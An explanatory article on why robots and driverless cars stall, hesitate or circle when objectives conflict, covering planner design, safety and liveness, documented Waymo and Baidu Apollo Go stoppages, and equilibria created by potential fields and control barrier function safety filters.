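# Deadlock, freezing and oscillation in robots and autonomous vehicles whose objectives conflict

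## What does it mean for a robot to be stuck between its objectives?

Mobile robots and driverless cars usually work toward several objectives at once. A delivery robot must reach an address, avoid collisions, stay where it is allowed to drive, and leave room for people. Most of the time one movement serves all of these objectives, but when none does, the machine may stop for good, hesitate, or repeat the same movement without making progress. Research on the problem comes from control theory, motion planning, and the study of computer programs that run at the same time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a 2025 thesis, traces deadlock to eleventh-century philosophy, where it appeared as an insoluble choice that raised questions about free will.

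A robot might be told to reach a goal in the next room and to stay at least one metre from people. The doorway is 90 centimetres wide, and a person is standing in the middle of it, talking to someone inside. Any path through the doorway passes within half a metre of the person, so the robot can't go through it and follow both instructions. Both instructions are reasonable, and the robot is working properly.

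What happens next depends on the robot's design. One robot stops at the one-metre line and waits there for as long as the person stays. Another rolls forward until it is too close, backs away, finds the space in front of it clear, and rolls forward again. A third turns round and uses a second door at the far end of the corridor, which takes 80 seconds instead of 20.

A deadlock is a state in which one or more robots stop making progress and will not resume unless something outside them changes or a special procedure intervenes. Oscillation is repeated switching between actions or directions without progress, including slow loops. Freezing is stopping because the planner classifies every available path as unsafe or forbidden, and it can be temporary or permanent. *Dense Crowd Flow-Informed Path Planning* (Pruc, Zilberstein and Biswas, 2022) describes a robot that meets a large moving crowd,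 classifies all forward movement as unsafe and stops.

The robot at the one-metre line is both frozen and in deadlock, but either can happen without the other. A robot is in deadlock without being frozen when its controller halts at a point where the forward and backward terms cancel, even though a safe path exists. If a planner finds no path among one batch of random candidates but finds one in the next, with nothing outside having changed, the robot froze briefly but was never in deadlock.

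It is less clear whether a robot that takes a detour is stuck. *L2B* (2020), a paper on robots in crowds, counts unnecessary detours as part of the freezing problem, but a robot that takes one still arrives and loses only time. Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) give a useful definition of conflict in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey that lists the doorway among its standard test scenes. They define two parties as being in conflict only if every preferred path of one overlaps every preferred path of the other for some stretch of time, so there is no conflict if either has another preferred path that is free. They also point out that people get through doorways with little effort, because one person slows down just enough for the other to go first.

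Usage varies across the literature. The 2025 thesis reserves "deadlock" for a stalemate over a shared resource and uses "livelock" for robots that stay busy without progressing. The broader definitions above apply to one robot as well as several, and count livelock as oscillation when the activity repeats.

### The parts of the robot

The stop at the door can begin in any of five parts of the robot's software. Perception turns camera and laser readings into a map of the robot's surroundings. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, part of the manual for an open-source robot navigation package, describes a common form of this map called a costmap, a flat grid in which each cell is unknown, free or occupied, or has a cost for being near an obstacle. Prediction estimates where moving things will be in the next few seconds. At the door, it estimates whether the person is about to step aside.

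Planning picks a route, which in a driverless car involves several jobs. Autoware's *Planning component design*, which documents an open-source driving system, separates choosing roads from handling lane changes, intersections and stop lines. The part of Autoware that sets the car's speed receives the map, the car's own motion, the predicted objects and the raw obstacle points, according to Autoware's *Behavior Velocity Planner*, so a bad prediction enters the planner like any other input.

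The controller turns the planned path into wheel speeds many times a second. A supervisor above these layers starts the planner and the controller and intervenes when they fail. Nav2's supervisor can clear suspected false obstacles from the map, back the robot up, or spin it in place. If none of this works, it can message an operator. For a driverless car, that may lead to remote assistance, in which a distant person advises the vehicle while it still drives itself.

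### Hard constraints, soft constraints and scores

A hard constraint is a condition that the planner may never violate. A soft constraint is a condition that the planner may violate at a cost. Chandra and colleagues write the planning problem in a form that shows where each kind goes. The planner looks for the path and commands that minimise

J(x₀, u₀) + J(x₁, u₁) + … + a final cost,

where x is the robot's state at each time step, u is the command it carries out, and J is the cost of that pair. The search is subject to conditions: the robot moves as its mechanics allow, its body never overlaps another body, and it ends at the goal. Whatever sits in the sum is soft, and whatever sits among the conditions is hard. If the one-metre rule joins the conditions, the person never moves and there is no second door, the problem has no solution at all. The mathematics is silent on what a robot should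 then do. Somebody has to program an answer, and the obvious one is to stop.

The same scoring rule can produce every behaviour at the door. Suppose the planner adds one penalty point for each second until arrival and 100 points for passing within a metre of a person.

- Squeezing past takes 20 seconds and costs 120 points.
- Going round by the second door costs 80.
- Waiting for the person to leave and then driving through costs 20 plus the predicted wait.

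If the predicted wait is 40 seconds, waiting carries a penalty of 60 points, and the robot waits. At 70 seconds the penalty is 90 points, and the robot takes the detour. If the person shifts from foot to foot and the prediction swings between 40 and 70 seconds, the robot repeatedly sets off for the second door and turns back. Each decision minimises the predicted penalty at that moment, but the robot makes no progress. If someone locks the second door, the robot squeezes past the person as soon as the predicted wait exceeds 100 seconds. If the one-metre rule is hard as well, the robot can't squeeze past and waits for as long as the person stands there.

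Real planners score many more candidates. Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller* describes a planner that generates 1,000 candidate movements per cycle by default. It takes the best commands from the previous cycle, adds random variation, and simulates each result over 56 steps of 0.05 seconds. Scoring functions called critics then add up weighted penalties for factors such as being far from the goal, lagging along the path, and running close to obstacles. A collision adds 1,000,000. The controller blends the candidates, giving more weight to those with lower penalties, and a separate check looks for collisions in the first two seconds of the result. Avoiding collisions is therefore a soft constraint with a very large penalty during scoring, and becomes a hard constraint only in the final check.

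With those settings, the controller plans 2.8 seconds ahead (56 steps of 0.05 seconds), in which the robot covers 1.4 metres at its default top speed of half a metre per second. None of the controller's candidates reach a door at the far end of the corridor, so only the route planner above it can take that door into account. According to the manual, the safety margin around obstacles must also be smaller than the tightest space the robot has to pass through, because otherwise the controller tends to stay out of that space. A robot with too wide a margin can therefore get stuck at an empty doorway.

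### Safety and liveness

The most precise terms for this come from computer science. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of property that one has to prove about a program. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good, such as arrival, eventually happens. In Lamport's own example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety property was that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. The safety proof holds even for runs in which one process never gets a turn. Lamport had to rule out such runs only when proving liveness.

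Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. The definitions are then:

- P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening part has some continuation that satisfies P.

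They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. In "Go through the door without coming within a metre of anyone", going through the door is the liveness property and keeping a metre away is the safety property.

A recording can show a collision because it happens at an identifiable moment. But no finite recording can prove that a robot violated the requirement "the robot eventually gets through the door", because even after standing still for an hour it might yet go through. In practice, investigators can solve this problem by setting a deadline. "The robot gets through within ten minutes" is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because if the robot hasn't got through after ten minutes, the violation is visible and nothing the robot does later can undo it.

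Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property and continued progress as liveness, while Chandra and colleagues, like many roboticists, treat deadlock as a failure of liveness. They classify it differently because deadlock in a closed program is a recognisable state from which no step is possible, whereas a robot's surroundings are open, and the person in the doorway may move at any time.

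A robot that never moves will never drive into a wall, break a speed limit or enter a forbidden zone. It satisfies nearly every safety property that an engineer would think to write down. One exception is "no person is ever within a metre of the robot", since a person can walk up to it. Chandra and colleagues report that roboticists often see robots come to rest for the sake of safety. They add that general navigation work usually makes safety a hard constraint and liveness a soft one. Under that arrangement, the robot stands still whenever the two conflict.

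Yet a motionless robot can still hurt people. A robot parked in a doorway blocks the way out in a fire, and a driverless car stopped in a traffic lane can hold up an ambulance without breaking a rule like "do not hit anything". The problem is in how people wrote the list of bad things, because "never block an emergency route" is also a safety property, and a stationary machine can violate it. Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, reported new limits in California meant to keep driverless cars out of the way during emergencies. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area that emergency officials mark off. A car that stays put disobeys an order to leave, even though the usual fallback for a car in trouble is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped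 state.

### Telling a conflict from a fault

To someone in the corridor, a robot stuck between its objectives looks the same as one with a dead motor, one whose software has labelled a coat on a hook as a person, or one that is sensibly waiting for somebody to carry a box through. The way to tell these cases apart is to ask what single change would have set the robot moving.

| Cause of the stop | What would have set the robot moving | Records that show it |
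|---|---|---|
| Conflict of objectives | Relaxing one objective, with the map and the hardware as they were | Candidate actions, with their scores and the reason for each rejection |
| Hardware or network fault | Repairing the part or the connection | Commands sent, beside the wheel motion measured; status of components and links |
| Perception error | Correcting the map, with every objective kept | Raw sensor data, beside the map that the planner used |
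| Justified wait | Nothing but the event that the robot was waiting for | A named reason for the stop, its expected end, and the time of release |

An engineer with good logs can run much of this test on a computer by feeding the recorded inputs back into the planner and changing one thing at a time. A justified wait, such as stopping at a red light, is the hardest case to distinguish from a conflict. The mechanism is the same, since dropping the rule about red lights would also make the car move, but a red light is expected to end. If the signal breaks and stays red, the wait becomes a deadlock.

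Existing software records some of what the test needs. ROS's *FollowPath* page documents a message definition from Nav2, which runs on the ROS framework. The definition has separate error codes for a failure in the robot's position data, an invalid path, exhausted patience, a failure to make progress, and the absence of any valid command. A frozen robot would be expected to produce the last of these. "Failed to make progress" is more ambiguous, because either slipping wheels or oscillation could cause it.

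For driverless cars, Autoware's *Planning factors* lists reasons for a stop, including a traffic signal, a crosswalk, an obstacle on the route, and a lack of room beyond a no-stopping area. Each reason comes with the distance to the stopping point and a status that changes from "approaching" to "stopped". This is nearly enough information for an investigator to recognise a justified wait. But the default version leaves out reasons from any planning module it has not mapped to a category, so a stop with no listed reason does not prove a fault.

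*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) provides a more direct sign of conflict. Its robots move under virtual forces that pull them toward goals and hold them away from obstacles. The software computes a measure from the separate forces to detect when they leave only a small net force, and declares a stall once the measure passes a threshold. At the doorway, a log of those forces would show a strong push forward, a strong push back and almost no net force. For a robot that had reached its goal, the log would show only weak forces, and for one with a dead motor, it would show a strong net force but no motion.

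Public records are much less detailed. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), from HASS COE, a safety centre at the US Department of Transportation, classifies reports of disengagements, which occur when a car's automated driving mode switches off. It attributes about 24 percent of those with a known cause to prediction, 21 percent to planning, 17 percent each to perception and to system problems, 11 percent to control and 9 percent to localization, the car's estimate of its own position. The descriptions were too sparse to reveal root causes, so these shares show only which function fell short. A car that stopped because two rules clashed could be counted under "planning" along with a car that had an ordinary software bug.

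California has since dropped disengagement reports, saying they gave no meaningful insight into safety. Its April 2026 rules define "system failure" and "vehicle immobilization" separately. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably, while vehicle immobilization applies only to cars running without a driver. The distinction helps, but "immobilization" describes an outcome that either a conflict of objectives or a dead motor can cause.

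## When have robotaxis and other robots stalled in public?

The California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services, defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Like "vehicle immobilization", the term covers stops from any cause. Companies usually treat their counts as confidential, so the public learns about stalled robotaxis mainly from bystanders' videos and the few episodes that officials investigated. Most of the American cases below involve Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, and the best documented began with a power cut.

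### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and people posted videos of Waymo cars stopped at them. Fortune reported that some cars stopped before the intersection with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident found five crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

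Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then goes in order of arrival. According to Waymo's blog post of 23 December, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car could also send staff a request to confirm that it should go, and it then stood still until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced this check in its early days on the road and thought it had worked well in smaller outages. On 20 December, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. In its first statement, which Smart Cities Dive printed, Waymo said that cars had stood longer than usual to confirm the state of intersections, but did not mention the staff.

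Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account on 30 January 2026, in a public filing that answered the commission's questions. The company said that the first signals went dark at noon, about an hour before PG&E's start time for the outage, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back because its buildings had lost power. Around 5 p.m. the confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

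Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of those stops. People had to retrieve them manually after the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA).

SFCTA also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the outage zone. The 1,593 stops include those caused by congested merges, erratic drivers and other stationary vehicles, so the total doesn't show how many cars were waiting for confirmation. Waymo said only that "a subset" of the cars that had asked for confirmation remained stationary at dark signals. Without the size of that subset, nobody outside the company can work out what share of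 the encounters with dark signals went wrong.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also for the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 separate incidents reported between 2 p.m. and midnight that same day, compared with six for the Saturday before. A quarter of the 42 reports mentioned more than one car. Seven described stopped Waymos blocking city buses and trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The stalls also held up emergency crews, including an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. First responders documented moving stuck cars in at least four incidents, while Waymo knew of two.

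The busiest period for these reports was between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars already out still had to leave through the same dark intersections. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the city that the company had let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations.

Cooper was speaking at a hearing on 2 March 2026 before a committee of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the committee that the trouble came from the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark intersections. Under questioning, the company said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quoted Cooper's admission that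 "we did not perform well".

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it had per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity to respond. In January, its representative had refused to give the commission even the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count three weeks later, but said it still claimed confidentiality for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

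Outsiders had considered other causes. In the days after the outage the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing as Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, offered three possibilities:

- The blackout had taken down wireless links, so that no advice could reach the cars.
- Advice reached the cars, but their own software judged every suggestion unacceptable.
- Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many of them.

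Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, which gave some reason to suspect the wireless links. But Waymo's explanation describes slow answers, not lost connections, and doesn't suggest that cars rejected advice, so it best fits the third possibility. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had come to a similar view, telling reporters that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software.

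The stall is best described as caution under uncertainty. According to Waymo, the cars usually recognised that the signals were dead, and most of the stopped cars later drove away, so neither perception nor hardware explains most of the problem. On an ordinary day the same pause would have been justified, because an answer usually came promptly. That evening the cars stayed in place because they were required to have the answer before entering the intersection, and that requirement took priority over getting out of everyone's way.

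Waymo's remedy supports this reading. In the television report *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Jain explained that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, and that cars at dark traffic lights then don't need to contact remote assistance. Waymo relaxed one requirement without changing the sensors or motors. No public case comes closer to a documented conflict, but this is still an inference because Waymo has not published the planner's record for any of the 1,593 stops.

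### Gridlock, a green light and a dead-end street

On 4 July 2026, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars sat in gridlock in San Francisco. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) gathered these details from local television and other outlets. One resident described sitting in traffic for two hours, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty vehicles. The report does not give the exact number of cars or how long each one stood.

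A Waymo spokesperson blamed severe congestion, a surge of travellers and unplanned road closures. The company said some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery as they idled. The cars that drove off were probably justified in waiting, much like the human drivers around them. For the others, the wait started the same way but ended in a simple fault, an empty battery. It is unclear from Waymo's statement whether its planner weighs the remaining charge against keeping a place in the queue. If it does, the objectives conflicted here too, since every minute of waiting reduced the car's ability to move later. It is also unclear how much of the jam the cars caused.

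A smaller case from the same summer is harder to classify. On 20 May 2026, a woman named Emily posted a TikTok video of two Waymos stopped in front of her at a traffic light. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*, published in June, reported that she sat through ten green lights before calling 911, and that the cars had not moved after 50 minutes.

Her account is the only evidence for the length of the wait, because the video lasts just 91 seconds. Ten cycles of an ordinary traffic light take perhaps 20 minutes, so either this light was very slow or much of the wait came after she stopped counting. If one Waymo was behind the other, the rear car was only queuing and there is just one stall to explain. The cause could have been a lack of response from remote assistance, a false detection of an object in the road by the front car's software, or a broken component. The video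 is consistent with all of these, so the case should not be counted as a conflict.

A minor collision can also stall a group of cars. In early December 2025, two weeks before the blackout, another TikTok video showed three Waymos in a "standoff" on a San Francisco street. Waymo told reporters that two empty cars had touched at low speed while making a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, according to California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*. The third car was behind them and could not get past. Waymo's roadside team then drove the two cars back to the depot manually. The company did not explain why the two cars failed to avoid each other. This stall differs from the one in Austin, where several undamaged robots each waited for the others.

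### Cars that drove in circles

Oscillation has also occurred in public. On 9 December 2024 a Waymo taking a passenger, Mike Johns, to catch a flight circled a parking lot eight times. Johns filmed his call with a support agent, and the video spread in January 2025. The agent suggested that the car might have a "routing issue" but could do little to stop it, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo told reporters that its support team eventually stopped the circling and that the car then completed the trip. The company put the delay at just over five minutes and said that a later software update had fixed the problem, as Fox LA's *Waymo passenger almost misses flight after car drives in circles* reported.

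Waymo evidently regarded the loop as a software fault, since an update fixed it, but "routing issue" doesn't identify the cause. The route itself may have contained a loop, or the route planner may have kept choosing an exit that a lower layer of the software kept rejecting. The second possibility would be a conflict between two parts of the car that were each working as designed. A software update could fix either problem, so its success doesn't show which one occurred.

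In the same month, Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* described another of the company's cars circling a roundabout with nobody inside. It is unclear how the loop ended. Waymo's staff cannot steer a car remotely, but they can give it a waypoint (a spot to drive to), and a waypoint elsewhere might have broken the pattern. Without a stated cause, the 37 laps show little more than that a car can repeat a movement for a long time without anything stopping it.

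### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). By the next day, police had issued a preliminary finding of "system malfunction" but gave no details. AP reported that more than 100 cars were affected, while Reuters (2026) reported at least 100, citing a traffic officer in a video. Some cars stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, and a few passengers were afraid to get out.

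Nobody has published how long the cars were stopped. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that one passenger, Lu Guanggu, told the Chinese outlet Jiemian that a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took nearly two hours. About half an hour into the stop, the car played a recorded message attributing the delay to a "network issue". Another passenger saw a message on the screen that the driving system had malfunctioned and that staff would arrive in five minutes, but they didn't. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped cars. The police reported no injuries.

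In San Francisco, cars stopped at different dark traffic signals over several hours, and most of them later drove on. In Wuhan, a large part of a fleet stopped in one evening on roads with no unusual traffic problems, which suggests a shared cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Wuhan is the clearest example of a fault among the public cases.

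A fault may be only part of the explanation, though. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news site's article marking a hundred days since the stoppage, stated that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. It named no official source. If this is right, either restoring the connection or dropping the rule would have set the cars moving, and Baidu's engineers had chosen the rule. Zhu said that a car in that position should ideally pull over to the roadside. A draft national standard, ready for approval in June 2026, similarly requires an automated vehicle to find a reasonable course of action with its onboard system when communication or remote assistance fails.

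One industry source in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return, said the stalls in Wuhan and San Francisco were of the same kind, with cars triggering a safety fallback and stopping in place. That doesn't match Waymo's account, in which the cars were waiting for an answer and would have driven on once it came.

On 2 April 2026 a local transport official said that the authorities were investigating the root cause of the Wuhan failure and would publish their conclusions, but they seem not to have done so yet. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what set off the failure or what it had changed. China meanwhile stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Standard (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). It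 had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

Users could call Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts of Wuhan from August. In November, local authorities still described road tests in one of those districts as preparation for a return in stages, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

### Stalls that nobody reports

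Stalls that don't involve a crash are seldom publicly recorded. The blackout gives a rough estimate of how many go unreported. San Francisco recorded 42 incidents, while Waymo counted 1,593 stops, or about 38 stops for every report, even though many people were watching the cars closely that night. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because one report can cover several cars and the city started counting two hours later. SFMTA also said its records were significantly too low because its employees had prioritized running the transport system over paperwork.

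Waymo's count of 1,593 stops covers only eleven hours of one day, and without the same figure for a normal Saturday, it is impossible to tell how many of them the blackout added. The 120-second threshold excludes shorter hesitations, even if a car repeats them at every corner. It also excludes circling, because a car that drives round a parking lot for five minutes never stops. The count may also include cars that didn't need help. Waymo has pointed out that nobody can be sure a car that received help needed it unless an expert reviews each event.

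These cases don't show which company's cars stall most, because a large fleet in cities where many people carry phones gives bystanders many chances to film a stall. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas at the time of the blackout, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The problem is also older than the videos suggest. San Francisco's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis standing still and blocking traffic in the months before August 2023, when the state approved the commercial service.

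All of these machines were cars. The commission's definition applies to passenger services, so its count excludes delivery robots stuck on pavements and carts stuck in hospital corridors. A warehouse robot that halts in an aisle does so on private property, in front of employees who can restart it. These other robots have planners with the same kinds of objectives and could stall in the same ways, but we can't estimate how often they do from the robotaxi cases.

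The largest gap in the public evidence is what caused these stalls. No operator appears to have released its planner's log of rejected movements for any of them, so the public has only company statements, a preliminary police finding, and videos of stopped cars.

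## Why can a controller come to rest before reaching its goal?

A published controller is easier to examine than a stalled robotaxi because its equations give the command for every position, so anyone can calculate where the robot will stop. An equilibrium is a state in which the controller commands no further movement. Ideally, the goal would be the only equilibrium, but the standard ways of combining movement toward a goal with obstacle avoidance create others, and a robot can stop at one of them even with open floor on both sides.

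### Attraction and repulsion

Oussama Khatib gave the problem its classic form in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986). Khatib's robot moves as if the goal attracted it and the obstacles repelled it. The two forces are:

- Pull toward the goal: k × d, where d is the distance to the goal.
- Push away from an obstacle: η × (1/ρ − 1/ρ₀) / ρ², where ρ is the distance to the obstacle. Beyond the distance ρ₀ there is no push.

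The constants k and η set the strengths of the attraction and repulsion. Each force is the slope of an artificial energy, ½kd² for the goal and ½η(1/ρ − 1/ρ₀)² for the obstacle. The sum of these energies is called a potential field. It is like a landscape in which the goal lies in a hollow, a steep hill surrounds each obstacle, and the robot moves downhill.

Suppose k and η are 1, ρ₀ is 2 metres, and a wide, flat obstacle lies across the robot's path with its near face 5 metres short of the goal. One metre from the face, the pull toward the goal is 6 and the push from the obstacle is 0.5, so the robot advances. At 40 centimetres, the pull is 5.4 and the push is 12.5, which would drive the robot back. The forces cancel at about 51 centimetres, and the robot stops there permanently. It is in deadlock but not frozen, because the controller has no term for going round the obstacle.

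Koren and Borenstein, in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* (1991), listed four limits of the method and supported them with experiments on a real robot. Robots get trapped where the forces cancel. They fail to pass between closely spaced obstacles, because the repulsive forces from two door posts add up in front of the opening. They also oscillate, both near obstacles and in narrow passages.

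### Equilibria that no smooth field can avoid

A better-shaped landscape removes some of these traps, but it cannot remove every equilibrium away from the goal. *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) shows that any smooth field keeping the robot off every obstacle must contain at least one equilibrium besides the goal for each separate obstacle.

Even a single round obstacle can stop a robot before it reaches its goal. From some starting points behind the obstacle, the robot passes on the left, and from others on the right. In a smooth field, neighbouring starting points lead to neighbouring paths, so from some point between the two groups the robot passes on neither side. That path can't reach the goal, and since a robot that always moves downhill can't circle, it has to end at an equilibrium.

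However, the extra equilibria can all be saddles, as they are in the fields Koditschek and Rimon constructed for robots that know all the obstacles in advance. A saddle is like the top of a mountain pass, where a ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest but the slightest nudge sends it down one side or the other. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that on a flat floor, the starting points that lead to a saddle form a curve with no area. A robot that starts at random has essentially no chance of being on that curve, and sensor noise and uneven wheels would push it off anyway.

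A stable equilibrium, by contrast, attracts robots from a whole region and pulls them back after a small disturbance. The practical aim is therefore a controller whose only stable equilibrium is the goal.

### How a safety filter works

Potential fields add the goal's attraction to the obstacles' repulsion, so a strong enough attraction can outweigh part of the repulsion. Newer designs handle the goal and the obstacles separately. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a nominal controller handles the task and a safety filter changes its command as little as necessary to satisfy a safety condition.

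The filter needs a control barrier function, written h. It is positive wherever the robot is safe, zero on the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. The safety condition limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary h is large, and the robot may approach quickly. On the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so the robot can never cross.

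Take a robot whose velocity is the control, so that it moves exactly as commanded. Its goal is at (4, 0), in metres. An elliptical obstacle has its centre at the origin, a half-width of 1 along the robot's approach and a half-width of b across it. A suitable barrier function is

h = x² + y²/b² − 1.

The nominal controller ignores the obstacle and commands the velocity (4 − x, −y), which points straight at the goal. The commanded speed in metres per second equals the robot's distance from the goal in metres, so at (−2, 0) it is 6 metres per second. At that point h is 3, and driving forward at speed v lowers h at the rate 4v, so with α = 1 the filter cuts the speed to 0.75. The filter allows less than 0.1 at (−1.1, 0) and no forward speed at (−1, 0).

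A related design also puts the goal into the calculation, using a control Lyapunov function, V. This function is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and from every position some command must make it fall at a required rate γ(V). Squared distance to the goal often serves. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada combined the two functions in 2014, in a controller that solves this problem at every step:

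minimise |u|² + p × w²

subject to

rate of change of V ≤ −γ(V) + w

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here u is the command, and α(h) generalizes α × h. The number w measures how far the robot falls short of the required progress, and p sets the penalty for that shortfall. A problem that minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints is called a quadratic program, and computers solve small ones quickly enough for real-time control.

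The barrier is a hard constraint, but progress is a soft one that the program can relax through w when the two conflict. Without this relaxation, the program could have no solution. With a single barrier, the relaxation ensures that some command is always permitted, but near an obstacle that command may be to stand still. The program therefore guarantees safety but not liveness, so the robot may never reach its goal.

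### A trap behind an ellipse

At (−1, 0), on the near side of the ellipse, the nominal controller commands (5, 0), straight into the obstacle. The filter removes the forward part of the command, which is all of it, so the robot stops. This holds for every value of b. Whether the point is a saddle or a trap depends on how a robot slightly to one side of it moves.

Move the robot a small distance y along the boundary. Two effects now compete:

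- The nominal command has a sideways part of −y, which draws the robot back toward the centre line.
- The boundary is no longer square to the robot's path. It slopes away at a gradient of y/b², so the forward push of 5 slides the robot outward at a speed of 5y/b².

Adding them gives

rate of change of y = (5/b² − 1) × y.

If b² is less than 5, the bracket is positive (+0.25 for b = 2), so the offset grows and the point is a saddle. If b² is more than 5, the bracket is negative (−0.44 for b = 3), so the offset shrinks and the robot slides back to the middle, where it is trapped.

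At (−1, 0), b² is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary, and 5 is the distance to the goal. The point is a trap when b² > 5, which means the obstacle's face is flatter there than a circle centered on the goal and passing through the same point. Each small step sideways along the face then takes the robot farther from the goal, and a controller that always heads for the goal steers it back. A single round obstacle can't trap this robot, because a goal on the far side is always farther away than the obstacle's radius.

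Repeating the calculation along the whole boundary for b = 3 gives two more equilibria, at (−0.5, 2.6) and (−0.5, −2.6), both saddles. A robot that meets the obstacle between them slides to the middle and stays there, while one that meets it beyond them slides round the end and reaches the goal. Seen from the goal, the saddles lie 30 degrees either side of the centre line. If the filter acts only at the last moment, every robot that starts behind the obstacle within that 60-degree wedge gets stuck.

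Mestres and colleagues proved that, except in borderline cases such as b² = 5, a filter of this kind creates an odd number of equilibria around any single bounded obstacle on a plane, with one more saddle than traps. The ellipse, for example, has one saddle when b = 2, and two saddles and a trap when b = 3. They also report that changing α, which makes the filter brake earlier or later, affects neither the position nor the stability of these equilibria, so it will not remove the trap.

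Even a saddle can delay a robot long enough that it looks stuck. With b = 2, a robot that arrives 1 millimetre off the centre line needs about 18 seconds to drift 10 centimetres to the side. If its top speed is 1 metre per second and the software scales every command down to fit that limit, it needs about 92 seconds.

### How general are the traps?

Engineers had used the quadratic program for several years before Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) first proved that it could trap a robot. Their paper, *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, used about the simplest case, a velocity-controlled robot and one round obstacle.

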